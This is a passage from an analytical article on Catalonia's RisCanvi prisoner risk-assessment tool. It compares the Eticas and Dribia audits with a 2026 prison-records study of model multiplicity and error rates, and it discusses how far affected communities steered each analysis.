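Catalonia's justice department did not respond to Desmarais before publication. Officials had earlier told AlgorithmWatch that RisCanvi guided decisions without determining them and that a high rating did not prevent release. Pueyo, who works at the University of Barcelona, replied that the tool reduces mistakes about whom to release and helps different professionals work together. He added that the people in charge can adjust the balance between false positives and false negatives.

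The department had already let Dribia examine its data, and had published the results. Dribia supported some of Eticas's criticisms. It found that the software had no documentation and depended on one consultant at an outside supplier, and it recommended publishing the code. But it disagreed with Eticas about fairness. It found no serious bias by sex, age or nationality in the full version, although the screening version made more errors in predicting reoffending by foreigners.

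Both auditors had commercial interests. Eticas also sells audits, so it can benefit from public concern about algorithms. Dribia, a data company, recommended replacing RisCanvi with a modern machine-learning model like one it had just trained, and it might hope to be paid for that work. These interests don't prove the findings wrong. Dribia's error rates are easier to trust because they come from individual prison records.

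### What the prison records showed

A larger study, Singh and Castillo's *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (June 2026), used records of 17,542 releases from Catalan prisons between 2010 and 2019. Singh and Castillo worked closely with the justice department's research centre, whose staff produce Catalonia's official reoffending statistics.

A return to prison should not always count as reoffending, because the person may have committed the crime before the first sentence. Singh and Castillo wrote a program to apply the legal rules, and the centre's researchers checked samples of its answers and explained the mistakes. They repeated this until the program's answers matched the researchers', then confirmed that it reproduced the official labels for every release from 2010 to 2015. They defined reoffending as a return to prison for a new crime within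 five years, to avoid counting arrests that never led to punishment.

They used the data to build simple models that add up points for risk factors, designed so that progress in prison, such as gaining education, could never raise a person's score. The table compares the results for 1,881 people released in 2019, of whom 29 per cent reoffended. The last column gives each person the lowest of their scores from 78 models.

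| Result | RisCanvi | Typical single model | Lowest of 78 scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions | 72% | 65% | 71% |
| False negative rate | 84% | 17% | 31% |
| False positive rate | 5% | 43% | 28% |
| Largest false positive gap between groups, in points | 7.5 | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| Largest false negative gap between groups, in points | 15.0 | 5.9 | 5.9 |

RisCanvi's predictions were right 72 per cent of the time, compared with 71 per cent for simply predicting that nobody would reoffend. The tool missed 84 per cent of the people who reoffended. Castillo had told AlgorithmWatch some years earlier that he did not find it inaccurate or biased. The new results are much less favourable and support Eticas's general complaint about reliability, though not its claim of randomness.

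RisCanvi's high false negative rate is partly due to the choice of cutoff. The figures closely match those from Dribia, which counted only a high rating as a prediction of reoffending. The 2014 report also counted medium ratings and found a false negative rate of 23 per cent. RisCanvi had changed by 2019 and the outcomes differ, but much of the gap probably comes from the different cutoffs.

Singh and Castillo mainly asked whether equally good models would give the same person different predictions. If they did, a prisoner's rating would depend on which model the government happened to choose. To measure this, they calculated the chance that two models picked at random would agree about a person. For example, if 60 of the 78 models predict that someone will not reoffend and 18 predict that they will, 60 × 18 = 1,080 of the 3,003 possible pairs disagree, so the chance of agreement is 64 per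 cent.

The average for everyone released in 2019 was 91 per cent. All 78 models agreed on nearly 70 per cent of people, and most disagreements were about people near the cutoff.

The agreement could have been much lower. Two models disagree about a person only when one of them is right and the other wrong, so disagreement is greatest when the mistakes are spread evenly across people. Singh and Castillo proved a minimum for the average agreement. If there are K models and the average model is wrong about a share e of people, then whenever Ke is a whole number,

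minimum agreement = 1 − 2Ke(1 − e)/(K − 1)

With 78 models that are each wrong about half the time, the minimum is about 49 per cent. It rises to about 54 per cent if each model is wrong about 35 per cent of the time, which is close to the error rate of the single models. The actual figure was far higher because the models tended to be wrong about the same people.

The models rated most people similarly even though they weighted the risk factors very differently, which is a reason to be cautious about Eticas's finding of arbitrary correlations. However, Singh and Castillo compared their own models, so they did not test whether RisCanvi's weights are arbitrary.

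### A lenient policy with more false positives

When equally good models give a person different scores, Singh and Castillo propose using the lowest. They base this on the legal principle that doubts should be resolved in the defendant's favour. A prisoner who can't see the formula would have little chance of showing that an equally good model would have given a lower score, so under this policy the lowest score applies automatically.

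The lowest-score policy is more lenient than their other models but stricter than RisCanvi. About 1,335 of the people released in 2019 did not reoffend. RisCanvi's false positive rate implies that it wrongly rated about 70 of them high risk, while the lowest-score policy would have wrongly rated about 370. The policy would have labelled about 40 per cent of all prisoners as likely reoffenders, compared with 8 per cent under RisCanvi.

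Some of the false positives come from the training data. For people released between 2015 and 2018, Singh and Castillo could include only those who had already reoffended, because nobody counts as a non-reoffender until five years after release. Reoffenders therefore made up more than half of the training data but only 29 per cent of the test group. A higher cutoff would reduce the false positives, but the models would miss more people who reoffend.

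Singh and Castillo discuss the risk to public safety from labelling too few people, and point out that their policy misses far fewer reoffenders than RisCanvi. They say much less about the extra prisoners their policy would wrongly label. A prisoner hoping for parole might well prefer RisCanvi's larger gaps between groups to a policy with a false positive rate five times as high. Nobody seems to have asked prisoners which they would choose, although the democratic argument would give them a say in value judgements like this one.

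### What each approach could find

Auditors can learn from interviews, but not from prison records, that a prisoner has never heard of RisCanvi or that a psychologist feels unable to challenge it. They still need the records to measure how many reoffenders the tool missed, whether its errors differed between groups and how often similar models agreed. Singh and Castillo acknowledge that their lives are far removed from those of the people RisCanvi assesses, and that this limits their ability to judge how prisons meet those people's needs.

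Some problems are visible only to someone who follows a score through the whole process. Singh and Castillo cite reporting by the journalist Pablo Jiménez Arandia on cases in which staff had lowered a high rating and explained why, but prosecutors still quoted the original rating to oppose parole. An auditor who counted staff overrides would record these cases as successful human oversight, although a prisoner or defence lawyer would know that the original score had continued to cause harm.

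Neither approach showed whether RisCanvi changes who gets parole. That would require comparing decisions made with the tool to similar decisions made without it, and the experiment by Portela and colleagues involved no real decisions.

### Who steered the analysis

Affected people had the most control in Cook County, where they helped lead the project and collect the data. In Philadelphia, they helped write a proposal that would have given them similar control over an audit, but the city had no pretrial tool to audit. In Pennsylvania, formerly incarcerated people testified and helped change the tool, but the commission chose which objections to accept and which analyses to run. People scored by New York City's release tool had no described role in the council that oversaw it, and defendants did not direct the work on the ACLU researchers' tool.

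Community involvement in the RisCanvi audit went beyond testimony but fell short of control. Irídia, an organisation close to prisoners, helped design the method and ran the interviews. The prisoners were mainly interviewees. Galdon-Clavell and colleagues do not report that prisoners chose the system, framed the statistical questions or checked the conclusions. Funding may have influenced the choice of system, since Women in AI's *Announcing the Results of the First DIVERSIFAIR Audit* presents the audit as the first for a project in which Eticas was a partner.

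This audit was partly community-led, by the standard that affected people should help choose the system, frame the questions, gather data and interpret results. Its most reliable findings came from the interviews, where prisoners and Irídia contributed most. They had the smallest role in the statistical part, which produced the mistaken claim of random outcomes. A statistician with access to the prison records would probably have prevented that mistake, but more community participation might not have.

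In the 2026 study, government researchers had more influence over the analysis than any other outsiders. They defined reoffending and corrected the labels, but had no part in the modelling decisions. Prisoners were included in the data but were not otherwise involved in the study.

There is no well-known community-led audit of COMPAS, and Eticas has not published one. Journalists, academics and the tool's maker produced the main analyses. A local group may have examined COMPAS without attracting much attention. People in Broward County who wanted to start an audit now could use the thousands of individual scores and court records that ProPublica has published, an advantage that Eticas and Irídia lacked.
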